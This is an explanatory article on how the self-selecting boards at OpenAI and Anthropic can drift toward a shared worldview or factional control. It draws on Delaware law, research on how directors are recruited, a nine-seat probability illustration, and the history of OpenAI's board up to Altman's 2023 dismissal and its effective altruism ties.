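# Shared worldviews and factional control on AI company boards that choose their own members

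## Who chooses the directors of an AI company

A board of directors is a small group with legal authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the company's largest decisions. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors. At OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, much of the power to choose directors belongs instead to people who were not elected by shareholders and who choose their own successors. The companies' founders helped choose the first of these people.

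Critics say that a board that chooses its own members tends to adopt a single worldview or come under the control of one group. OpenAI's board has drawn both complaints, from opposing sides. Critics of the board before November 2023 point to effective altruists, members of a movement that worries about catastrophe from AI, among other things. Critics of the board since then point to allies of Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the board dismissed that month and who returned within days.

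### How shareholders elect a board

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules apply. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders have no right to run the company day to day. They influence it mainly by electing directors each year, which Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211*, a law-school text, calls their "biggest voice" in the company's affairs.

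Under the default rules in Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, the company elects directors at a meeting every year, each share carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win. If a company with no fixed date for its meeting goes 13 months without an election, any shareholder can ask a Delaware court to order one. Between elections, the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason.

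In practice, ordinary boards also choose their own successors most of the time. Sitting directors usually nominate the only candidates, and where the most votes win, an unopposed candidate needs just one vote. The difference from a board that formally elects its own members is that shareholders can intervene. A shareholder who thinks the directors are complacent can nominate rival candidates, buy more shares, or gather a majority to remove the board, and directors know this when they choose nominees.

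A company can also depart from one vote per share. Delaware law lets it create a special class of shares whose holders elect particular directors or get more votes per share. Founders use such shares to keep control after they have sold most of the company, and Anthropic used a special class to give its trust a say over the board.

### Boards that fill their own seats

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and in Delaware it is typically a nonstock corporation. If the corporation has members, they elect its governing body, much as shareholders would. Professional societies often work this way, giving a vote to people who pay dues. But founders can also set up a nonprofit without voting members, and many do. When a director leaves one of these nonprofits, only the other directors have the authority to fill the seat.

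A self-selecting board is a board or trust whose sitting members choose new members and fill vacancies. Charitable foundations and private universities have long used this arrangement. Delaware law sets no limit on how long a nonprofit's directors may serve, according to Independent Sector (2016), an American association of charities. A state attorney general can take a charity to court for misusing its assets, but does not ordinarily decide who sits on its board.

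A board has good reason to choose its own members, because if outsiders could vote the directors out, anyone with enough money or supporters could change the charity's purpose. But the same rule keeps out people who would correct a series of bad appointments.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit of this type, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge after the organisation created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. By November 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman* that shareholders elsewhere can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors could not. In October 2025 a restructuring made the commercial company OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with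 a stated public purpose. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints and removes all of the company's directors, and that many of the foundation's directors sit on both boards. Whoever chooses the foundation's directors therefore indirectly chooses who runs the company.

At Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, the self-selecting body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which stands above the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect four of the seven directors through a special class of shares. The founders control the vote for the other three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which preceded its sale of shares to the public, a company that the co-founders organised holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of those three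 directors. The founders also helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Most other leading developers have owners who can replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent company Alphabet, hold shares with extra votes. Elon Musk controls xAI. Microsoft's directors face an ordinary shareholder vote. A company that one person controls raises many concerns, but his power to remove directors is enough to explain why they defer to him, without a theory of how like-minded people recruit one another. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people disagree partly about the character of the group that selects its own members.

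### Outlook, faction, capture and independence

People who accuse a board of capture often mean different things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another. Four terms help distinguish these accusations.

- Homogeneity of outlook: the members share beliefs about what matters and what is risky, whatever their age, sex or profession.
- Faction: a set of members who share a tie or an aim and tend to act together on appointments and major decisions.
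- Capture: control of a board by a faction that uses it for the faction's ends where these depart from the board's duty.
- Independent director: a director with no job at the company and no material financial tie to it.

Companies rely heavily on director independence, but it shows less than they sometimes suggest. A close friend of the chief executive can count as an independent director. Delaware law looks further when a court reviews a deal in which an insider has a personal stake. Under the Delaware Code, a family or professional relationship with that insider can disqualify a director from counting as disinterested if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's judgment. Even then, the court considers only a particular transaction and a particular person who stands to gain from it. A shared belief that AI might kill everyone does not by itself create this kind of relationship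 between two directors.

An invented case shows that a board can have some of the four without the others. A charity owns a vaccine company, and the charity's five directors fill their own vacancies. None of them works for the company or has money in it, so all five are independent. All five think that a new pandemic is the gravest danger the world faces, and that preparing for one should come before cheaper treatment for existing diseases. They reached this view separately, first met on the board, and divide differently over each new appointment, so the board has homogeneity of outlook but no faction.

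In a variation of this example, the five directors are still independent but disagree about nearly everything, including pandemics. Three of them once worked at the same hospital, trust one another, and vote as a bloc whenever a seat falls vacant. They are a faction with a majority but no shared outlook. They have not captured anything yet, because they choose capable people and run the company for the charity's purpose. Capture begins when they use their majority to sell the company's best vaccine, for far less than it is worth, to a firm run by an old hospital colleague. At that point they still disagree about pandemics and have no job at the vaccine company or money in it.

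A director can also lack independence but be suitable in every other way. If the charity gave one of the five seats to the vaccine company's head of research, that director would not be independent but might be the only one to speak against the sale.

Capture, by definition, requires a faction that takes control of the board. The faction's members need not share a philosophy, and directors can share one without having captured the board.

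### Three tests for an accusation of capture

Anyone who says that a group has captured a board should be able to say who proposed the members, what ties those members share, and whether they favored the group in breach of their duty as directors.

Nominations matter more on a self-selecting board than elsewhere, because only the existing directors can choose new ones. It helps to know who suggested a new director, who else the board considered, and whether anyone blocked a candidate. But most boards find people through acquaintances, and a friend's recommendation does not make the new director that friend's agent. Similarly, under the Delaware Code, a director's nomination by someone with a stake in a deal is not "of itself" evidence that the director is biased about the deal.

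Ties between directors vary greatly in strength. A director whose salary comes from an organisation that another director runs has a strong reason to keep that person happy, while two directors who once spoke at the same conference have almost no such reason. Marriages, investments, grants and long friendships fall somewhere in between. Anyone who counts all these ties equally will find a faction on nearly any board. Delaware law sets a demanding standard in a similar case, treating shareholders who lack control separately as a "control group" only if an agreement, arrangement or understanding gives them control together. A faction, as defined here, needs no such understanding, but its members must have a habit of acting together. The useful evidence is therefore the board's voting record, especially votes in which the directors with the tie voted together against those without it.

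Conduct is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because one has to know what the duty was. A director who sells company property to a relative at half its value has plainly breached it. But OpenAI's charter, as Confino noted, contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". That duty is so broad that almost any group with a sincere programme for AI can present its decisions as fulfilling it, and the group's opponents can present the same decisions as betraying it. Cases in which the group's interest visibly conflicts with the mission are more telling. Examples include a decision that enriched the members' friends or protected their employer at the mission's expense, or a reason that directors gave in private and hid in public. If a director outside the group would have voted the same way with the same information, that counts against capture.

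Evidence about nominations and ties can establish that a faction exists, but only evidence of how directors act can establish that it has captured the board. Evidence of conduct is harder to find, because directors' careers and affiliations are often public and board meetings are not. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to publish very much.

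### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, then give money or choose careers accordingly. It took shape around 2010, and its founders include the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Much of its early work compared charities that help the world's poorest people, such as those that distribute bed nets against malaria, and that work continues. Other adherents concentrate on the suffering of farmed animals, and others prioritize catastrophes that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently damage its prospects, such as engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. Donors close to the movement have funded a good deal of research on AI safety. Adherents disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether working inside an AI company makes one more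 or less likely. The movement has no membership list, and some people who share its ideas or take its grants reject the label, so it is often unclear whether a given director belongs to it.

### Musk v. Altman

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's board comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He accused the company and its leaders of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit for the good of humanity. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The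 Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so they did not decide whether his allegations were true.

The testimony and the unsealed documents matter more than the result for studying the board. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 and lost their seats when he returned, gave evidence about that decision, and Altman testified too. Sworn accounts are better evidence than the anonymous briefings reported in the press until then, but they still come from people with reputations to defend, in a case brought by the owner of a rival AI company. Messages and notes from the time deserve more weight than recollections, because by 2026 every witness knew how the dismissal had turned out.

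## How founder-chosen boards come to share one outlook

A self-selecting board can come to share one worldview without anyone planning it, even when each choice along the way is sensible. The founders fill the first seats with people they know. When a seat opens, the members suggest people from their own circles. Some of those people decline because they dislike the mission, and the sitting majority chooses among the rest. Members who keep losing votes have the most reason to leave.

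In the 1980s, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider made a version of this argument about organisations of every kind. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes the cycle he proposed, in which an organisation attracts and selects people who resemble its members and loses those who don't fit. Psychologists call this the attraction-selection-attrition model, and it predicts that the people in an organisation grow more alike over time. According to Jackson, Brett and colleagues, Schneider meant to counter psychologists' habit of explaining behaviour at work by technology, structure and environment instead of by who the workers were.

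Schneider's model has been cited far more often than it has been tested. *Do the People Make the Place?* (Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cited the model and found 321 studies that based hypotheses on it, 77 that tested any part of it, and only one that directly tested whether the cycle makes organisations homogeneous. Most of the studies were of individuals, teams or occupations, although Schneider's claim was about whole organisations.

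Some of the better evidence comes from South Korea. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* followed employees over several waves of tests of five standard personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The employees worked at three companies, in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals, according to Temple University's *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* Within the companies, the spread of scores narrowed over time. That supports Schneider on personality, but two equally conscientious people can disagree completely about whether AI is dangerous, so for boards it is more useful to look at how directors get their seats.

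### Where candidates come from

Founders have an ordinary reason to fill their first board with people they know. A new organisation has no track record, and they want directors who will still care about its purpose even when that requires sacrifices.

After the founders have chosen the first members, boards mostly keep recruiting through existing networks. BoardSource, an American organisation that supports nonprofit boards, regularly surveys chief executives and board chairs. In one survey, reported by Stanford Social Innovation Review, the two most common ways of finding new members were board members' personal or professional networks, named by 96% of respondents, and the chief executive's networks, named by 88%. In Britain, Historic England cites research by the charity Getting on Board in which 90% of charities said they had recruited most of their trustees by word of mouth and through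 existing networks. Charities advertised only 10% of vacancies.

The American percentages are approximate. Anyone who runs or chairs a nonprofit can answer the survey, and BoardSource's *Survey collection* describes the 2026 respondents as a non-random convenience sample. The main 2026 results also exclude grantmaking foundations, which may recruit differently from other nonprofits. Even if the 96% figure is far too high, personal networks would still be the normal route to a seat.

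Most nonprofits recruit board members from current or former participants in their programmes as well as through networks, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026), which summarises earlier BoardSource findings. A homeless shelter can ask someone who once stayed there, but an AI company whose stated beneficiary is humanity has no such obvious group to recruit from.

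The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* article gives three reasons why boards rely so much on people they know: they fear that outsiders will slow things down, they use seats to reward donors, and they believe that few suitable people are available. It was written by people who advise nonprofits on advertising board seats openly, so they have an interest in making the usual method look bad. But at least the fear of outsiders is easy to understand, because a director who brings in a stranger takes the blame if the stranger turns out to be difficult.

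Better data exist for listed companies, because American regulators have required them since 2003 to disclose what kind of person or firm recommended each new independent director. In *Searching For Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023) looked for these disclosures for 20,746 independent directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2020. They found them for only 5,330, or about 26%, so most companies seem to have ignored the rule. Search firms had recommended 44% of those 5,330 directors, sitting independent directors 30%, chief executives 15%, shareholders 10% and other executives 5%. These figures total more than 100% because some directors had more than one recommender.

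Search firms help with the problem of closed circles but don't solve it. Of the directors whom search firms recommended, 26% had a direct connection to somebody on the board, compared with 42% of those whom independent directors recommended. But when a search firm's candidate had a direct connection, it was to the chief executive in 70% of cases. Search firms also recommended more women and more people who were not white, but their candidates were more likely to have sat on a board before and had more experience as executives. A company that uses a search firm can therefore make its board look more varied while still choosing somebody whose career resembles those of the other directors.

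Indirect connections are even more common. Ferri and colleagues cite work by Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, who found that over 80% of new independent directors had a professional connection to the board they joined, either directly or through one intermediary. EY's guide for would-be directors, *The board service landscape* (2025), similarly says that candidates are usually only one degree of separation from the board or management. EY adds that many companies require previous experience on a public company's board, which rules out most people.

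Directors look for people whom somebody can vouch for, and none of this shows that they also look for people who agree with them. But friends and colleagues tend to have read the same things and worked on the same problems, so a board that recruits through them will often end up with members who agree.

### Candidates who decline

The evidence that people sort themselves into organisations that suit them is weaker. *Do People Make the Place?*, an early test of Schneider's model, studied people who received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. If people choose organisations that match their character, those who picked one should have differed clearly from those who picked the other. The two groups differed in their need for achievement, but in none of the other psychological needs measured. The researchers concluded that the idea had "only weak support".

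An offer of a seat on an AI company's board may filter people by their beliefs more than an ordinary job offer does, because candidates have to consider whether the company's mission is good. A person who thinks nobody should build very powerful AI will probably refuse to help govern a company that is building it. Someone who regards AI catastrophe as science fiction has little reason to join a board whose main purpose is to prevent one. If both kinds of people declined, the remaining members would think that the danger is real and that the company should continue anyway. They would share a fairly narrow set of beliefs, even if they disagreed about much else.

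This is conjecture, since organisations rarely publish the names of people who turned them down. Ferri and colleagues had the same difficulty with listed companies, where they could see who got each seat but not who else the board had considered.

Boards may also overestimate how many outsiders would say no. Consultants writing in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* had full figures for nine searches in which nonprofits advertised their board seats, and these drew 607 applications. The nonprofits they describe include a land trust and a historic house, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people would apply to oversee an AI company. But the response suggests that a board may have few candidates because it asked few people.

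### Whom the sitting members choose

Most research on this step concerns the chief executive, who helps to choose his own supervisors if he can influence the choice of directors.

Westphal and Zajac (1995), in *Who Shall Govern?*, studied 413 of the largest American companies from 1986 to 1991. New directors tended to be demographically similar to the chief executive when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and to the existing directors when the board was more powerful. Chief executives whose boards resembled them also tended to get more generous pay.

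The second half of this result gets less attention but matters more for self-selecting boards. A common way to limit a chief executive's influence is to give directors more power over appointments. Westphal and Zajac's finding suggests that new members would then tend to resemble the existing directors instead of the chief executive.

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied the process more directly, using board appointments at American companies from 1994 to 1996. They counted the chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the committee that nominates directors, or if the company had no such committee. Companies where the chief executive was involved appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray outsiders", people who don't work for the company but have a conflict of interest, such as a business relationship with it.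 When these companies did appoint an independent director, the share price reacted less favourably than at other companies. Investors seem to have thought that a director whom the chief executive had helped to choose would be a weaker check, although they may simply have thought less of those companies in general.

Only independent directors can now sit on the nominating committees of American listed companies, so chief executives can no longer take part in choosing directors as openly as they did in the 1990s. Yet Ferri and colleagues found that chief executives and other executives still recommended about 20% of the new independent directors whose recommender they could identify. They considered whether chief executives may know impressive people whom the other directors could not reach, or may want directors who are loyal to them.

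The data fit the loyalty explanation better. The chief executives' candidates had no better experience than the independent directors' candidates, and share prices did not respond better to their appointment. When they had a direct connection to the board, it was to the chief executive in 83% of cases, compared with 49% for the independent directors' candidates. Once they were on the board, shareholders cast more votes against them, which Ferri and colleagues take as a sign that they sided with management. The same people had not attracted unusual opposition on other boards. That makes it less likely that chief executives merely picked naturally deferential people, and more likely that directors behave differently towards the person who proposed them.

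Ferri and colleagues do not claim that the recommendation caused any of this. Three quarters of the directors are missing from their data, and boards choose candidates to suit their own circumstances. They also suspect that some companies hide the chief executive's part in a nomination, which would make the 15% figure too low.

### Who leaves first

Directors who are always in the minority work the same hours as everybody else and share the blame for decisions they opposed, so they probably leave sooner than their colleagues. In a webinar on open recruitment published by Nonprofit Quarterly, Daniel Student described a similar pattern at nonprofits that finally recruit someone with a new perspective. Everyone congratulates themselves, but a year later the newcomer leaves because he or she does not feel welcome, and the board believes it did everything it could.

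Student described what he had seen and gave no count. Ferri and colleagues have firmer evidence that bears on the point. Three years after their appointment, directors recommended by the chief executive were more likely than directors from search firms to remain on the board, and more likely to chair it or one of its committees. They rose further even though they drew more opposition from shareholders. However, the researchers did not record whether the search-firm directors who left did so because of disagreements.

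A dissenter who thinks the stakes are enormous may instead keep the seat because the majority would choose the replacement. This motive could be strong on a board that oversees an AI company, where members may believe that their votes affect the whole world.

### From listed companies to AI companies

Charities and large companies so often recruit board members through acquaintances that AI companies probably do too. AI companies may be even more prone to it, because a good board member needs to understand advanced AI and have no financial stake in it. Few people meet both conditions, and those who do often know one another.

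The two complaints about OpenAI's board are that members choose people like themselves and that a powerful chief executive surrounds himself with allies. Westphal and Zajac found both patterns among ordinary companies. Which one appears depends on whether the board or the chief executive is stronger, so a single organisation could show first one and then the other. Anthropic's trust has no chief executive among its members, so the more obvious risk there is that new trustees will resemble the existing ones.

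Other parts of the research apply poorly to boards that choose their own members. The studies of listed companies cover boards that shareholders can vote out. The OpenAI Foundation's directors face no such vote, which also means that nobody can measure shareholder opposition to them. The rule that Ferri and colleagues relied on, which companies obey poorly, doesn't apply to a charity that issues no shares. The tendency towards sameness is presumably stronger where these checks are missing, but these studies don't test that.

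A bigger problem is that Westphal and Zajac measured demographic similarity, reasoning that people who are alike in this way will sympathise with each other. But demographically similar people don't necessarily share an outlook. Four retired male economists, for example, could disagree bitterly about AI risk. The difference may not matter much at an ordinary company, since most directors accept that the company should make money, but at OpenAI or Anthropic, beliefs about AI are what is in dispute, and company filings don't list them.

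These studies also describe averages over hundreds or thousands of appointments. They make it reasonable to expect like-minded boards at AI companies, but finding out whether a particular board is like-minded requires looking at its members.

### An illustration with nine seats

The simple calculation below uses hypothetical numbers to show how much the sitting majority's vote can affect a board by itself.

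Nine directors govern an AI company. Six of them think it should slow down whenever its safety tests look worrying. The other three think falling behind less careful rivals is the greater danger. Directors leave one at a time, each equally likely to be next, and the remaining eight elect a successor by majority vote. The majority always picks somebody who agrees with it.

The first departure leaves a split of 6 to 2 or 5 to 3. Either way the majority wins the vote, and from then on it can only grow. Each of the three dissenters has an 8 in 9 chance of surviving any one departure, and so a chance of (8/9)^k of surviving k departures. Since there were three of them to begin with, the expected number left after k departures is

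3 × (8/9)^k

The chance that all three have gone by then is 1 − 3(8/9)^k + 3(7/9)^k − (6/9)^k, provided at least one director has left.

| Departures | Dissenters left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 18 | 0.4 | 67% |

This happens slowly. Spencer Stuart (2024), a recruitment firm that tracks the boards of large American companies, found that new directors made up 8% of all directors in 2024. At that pace, a board of nine replaces one member roughly every 17 months, so nine departures take twelve and a half years and eighteen take twenty-five. Turnover has not risen much since. Heidrick & Struggles (2026), another recruitment firm, counted 383 seats filled in 2025, exactly the average of the past 17 years, and only 53% of companies appointed anyone. A crisis can bring a decade's worth of turnover in a few days, as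 OpenAI's did in November 2023.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions that every member is equally likely to leave next and that the majority always fills vacancies from its own side. Under these assumptions, the last of the three dissenters leaves after an average of 16.5 departures. If each dissenter is twice as likely to leave next as each member of the majority, the average falls to just under ten. If the majority gives one vacancy in five to someone from the other side, and keeps control, the minority settles at about one fifth of the seats, or a little under two members, instead of dying out.

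The table would be the same if the six cautious directors were instead six friends of the chief executive. The six do not need to coordinate either. If each of them honestly votes for the candidate with the soundest judgment, and each thinks that sound judgment includes agreeing about the main danger, the minority disappears just as fast, so a board's unanimity is poor evidence that its members conspired.

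### When the split is five to four

The future of a board that divides 5 to 4 is much less certain. If one of the four leaves first, which happens 4 times in 9, the five outvote the remaining three, fill the seat, and have a majority of 6 to 3. If one of the five leaves first, which happens 5 times in 9, the remaining eight split 4 to 4 over the successor and elect nobody.

The two camps can then agree on a compromise candidate or leave the seat empty. If neither gives way, the next departure leaves four against three, and the side with four can fill both vacancies to gain a 6 to 3 majority. Each side is equally likely to be the one with four. Altogether, the original five end up in control 13 times in 18, or about 72% of the time, and the original four about 28% of the time. The smaller side had no chance when the split was 6 to 3.

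When a board is evenly split between camps, every seat matters more. Each camp has a reason to reject candidates it would otherwise accept, and a director who would like to retire has a reason to wait. The camps also grow more suspicious of candidates with no clear allegiance, because one of them might decide who controls the board for years. OpenAI's directors deadlocked over filling vacancies in this way during 2023.

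### What the arithmetic leaves out

Unlike the directors in the illustration, real directors change their minds as they argue with each other, learn how the company works, and see events prove them wrong. Majorities also regularly misjudge the people they appoint, who may hide their views or not yet have any on the question that later splits the board.

A majority might also want some opposition, because it needs an expert whom only the other camp can supply or thinks that outsiders will distrust a board with no critics. Investors, employees and regulators can also press for particular people, a board can add seats without waiting for anyone to leave, and its rules may require more than a bare majority.

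Finally, the illustration has only two camps, which disagree about a single question. A real board decides many questions, and directors who agree on one may disagree on another. Six directors who all believe that AI could be catastrophic can still split three to three over whether to dismiss the chief executive.

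## The case that effective altruists had captured OpenAI's board by 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to organisations in the effective altruism (EA) movement, and within days investors and commentators were blaming the movement for the dismissal. Most of these critics knew little about the directors' reasons, so they based their case on who the directors were and whom they knew.

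### The accusation

Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called himself OpenAI's first venture investor. In an opinion article that month for The Information, a technology news site, he wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone. He believed founders like Altman should lead their companies. He also mocked Toner's job title at a Georgetown University research centre, which he thought could make someone wrongly believe they understood how entrepreneurs work.

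Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was more tentative, writing that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted Armstrong and the technology writer James Ball, whose critique of OpenAI's structure began under the heading "It all starts with effective altruism". Roberts thought it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed.

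The effective altruist label was especially damaging at the time because Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous adherent, had just been convicted of defrauding customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Readers who knew effective altruism mainly through him were likely to think badly of any director connected with it.

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, published the day after the dismissal, Loeber noted that Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Another of its advisers worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism that had provided most of GovAI's funding. Loeber called GovAI "highly ideological" and objected to having two of OpenAI's six directors "so strongly and predictably aligned in their voting". He added that he was not accusing any director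 of acting on a conflict of interest.

The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before the board voted to dismiss Altman, some OpenAI executives discussed their fear that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". They did so in a Slack channel that included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal. One senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the Journal took to mean putting more distance between OpenAI and the movement. The New York Times reported that executives had also discussed removing Toner.

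The messages the Journal quoted are about the company's image. An executive might want directors with EA ties to leave because reporters will write about them, without believing that those directors control the board.

The documents support a stronger accusation than any of these people made. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's executive director joined OpenAI's board. When he left, one of his former employees took a seat. Her next employer after Open Philanthropy had started with a large grant from it, and another director helped govern one of effective altruism's main charities. By late 2023 two of the six directors came from this network, which also had family ties to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Two directors who thought alike needed only two more votes for a majority.

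### Who joined and who left

Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from OpenAI's tax filings, archived copies of its website and directors' LinkedIn profiles. His timeline is the only available source for several dates, and the records sometimes disagree. For example, Reid Hoffman's LinkedIn profile dates his arrival to March 2018, but OpenAI left him off its list of directors for that year. OpenAI named Shivon Zilis as a director in a March 2019 blog post but first included her in its filing for 2020. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, a report on her testimony at the 2026 trial, also gives 2020 as the year she joined.

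The table follows Loeber, except for Zilis's dates and the reasons taken from later evidence. The last column counts the directors with well-documented EA ties (Holden Karnofsky, McCauley and Toner).

| Date | Change | Reason for leaving, or who proposed the director | Directors with EA ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk and Sam Altman form the first board | Both were co-founders | 0 of 2 |
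| By December 2016 | Chris Clark, chief operating officer, joins, and perhaps Jonathan Levy | Proposer unknown | 0 of 3 or 4 |
| 2017 | Karnofsky joins in March; co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever join by December | Karnofsky's seat came with Open Philanthropy's grant | 1 of 6 |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves; Clark has left by then | OpenAI cited a possible conflict with AI work at Tesla, Musk's car company | 1 of 4 |
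| March 2018 | Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, joins | Proposer unknown | 1 of 5 |
| April 2018 | Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, joins | Proposer unknown | 1 of 6 |
| By December 2018 | Sue Yoon joins in September; Tasha McCauley joins on an unknown date | Proposers unknown | 2 of 8 |
| November 2019 | Yoon leaves | Reason unknown | 2 of 7 |
| 2020 | Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, joins | Altman invited her, she testified | 2 of 8 |
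| May 2021 | Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joins | Proposer unknown | 2 of 9 |
| September 2021 | Helen Toner joins | Probably Karnofsky | 3 of 10 |
| Autumn 2021 | Karnofsky leaves | His wife was helping to start Anthropic | 2 of 9 |
| January 2023 | Hoffman leaves | He cited possible conflicts with his investments; Altman reportedly forced him out | 2 of 8 |
| March 2023 | Zilis leaves | Musk was starting a rival company | 2 of 7 |
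| July 2023 | Hurd leaves | He was running for president | 2 of 6 |
| 17 November 2023 | The board removes Altman and Brockman | The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it | 2 of 4 |

The figure of ten directors in September 2021 is right only if Karnofsky was still on the board when Toner joined. OpenAI's filing for 2021 lists both, but that shows only that each served at some point in the year.

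When Musk left, OpenAI told the public that his departure would prevent a future conflict with Tesla. That may not have been the whole reason, since journalists later reported that he had proposed taking over OpenAI and that the other leaders had refused.

### The seat that came with a grant

The accusers' best document is Open Philanthropy's (2017) own published explanation of its grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, nearly as much as Musk contributed. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

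Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted influence. It expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" it. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), for analysis of future policy problems, and for good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to strengthen OpenAI's links with other groups that worried about AI risk, including one at Oxford that Open Philanthropy funded. When it reviewed the grant, it planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

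If an oil company had written this about a seat on an environmental charity's board, most people would call it an attempt to buy influence. But OpenAI's leaders knew what they were accepting. They had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the grant. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the explanation of the grant before it was published.

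OpenAI's leaders already shared much of Karnofsky's outlook. Open Philanthropy described them as "highly value-aligned with us", partly because they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI. The two organisations had disagreed about whether spreading AI widely would make it safer, since Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, although it expected some might arise. Karnofsky's arrival therefore strengthened the founders' existing concern about AI risk.

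OpenAI and Open Philanthropy also had personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. It also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI to be one of the two organisations that best fitted its criteria, but did not specify whether Amodei and Christiano had contributed to that judgment. If they had, influence between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy went both ways.

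The grant ran for three years, but Karnofsky stayed on the board for about four and a half. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant had included a board seat "for a few years". Loeber thought the seat looked permanent, but a reader commented on his timeline that the deal had lasted only three years. Open Philanthropy's explanation gives no term for the seat itself. If the reader was right, Karnofsky stayed on from 2020 because his fellow directors were content to keep him.

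### Did Karnofsky choose Toner?

Loeber inferred that Karnofsky picked Toner to take his seat. He based this on their shared past at Open Philanthropy, the seat's apparent permanence, and OpenAI's website, which dropped Karnofsky and added Toner in October or November 2021. The website is poor evidence because OpenAI had announced Toner's appointment on 8 September and was slow to update its list of directors.

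Other sources support part of the inference. Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal interview from December 2023, describes Toner as succeeding Karnofsky, her former manager. Later biographical accounts, citing a profile in the Australian Financial Review, state that he invited her to replace him. That is probably true, since a departing director who cares about a subject will naturally suggest somebody he trusts to keep working on it.

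But Karnofsky could not appoint her by himself. According to Loeber's timeline, the board had nine members before she joined. If the board decided by ordinary majority, she needed five votes. Karnofsky and McCauley had two, so at least three directors without known EA ties would have had to agree.

When OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment, Altman praised her "emphasis on safety" as critical to the organisation's efforts, and Brockman, then chairman, valued her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI". The announcement also mentioned her earlier work at Open Philanthropy. Welcoming statements are always warm, so these are weak evidence of how enthusiastic the two men were. But the announcement does show that Toner's background was public and that her views on AI risk were part of the reason for appointing her.

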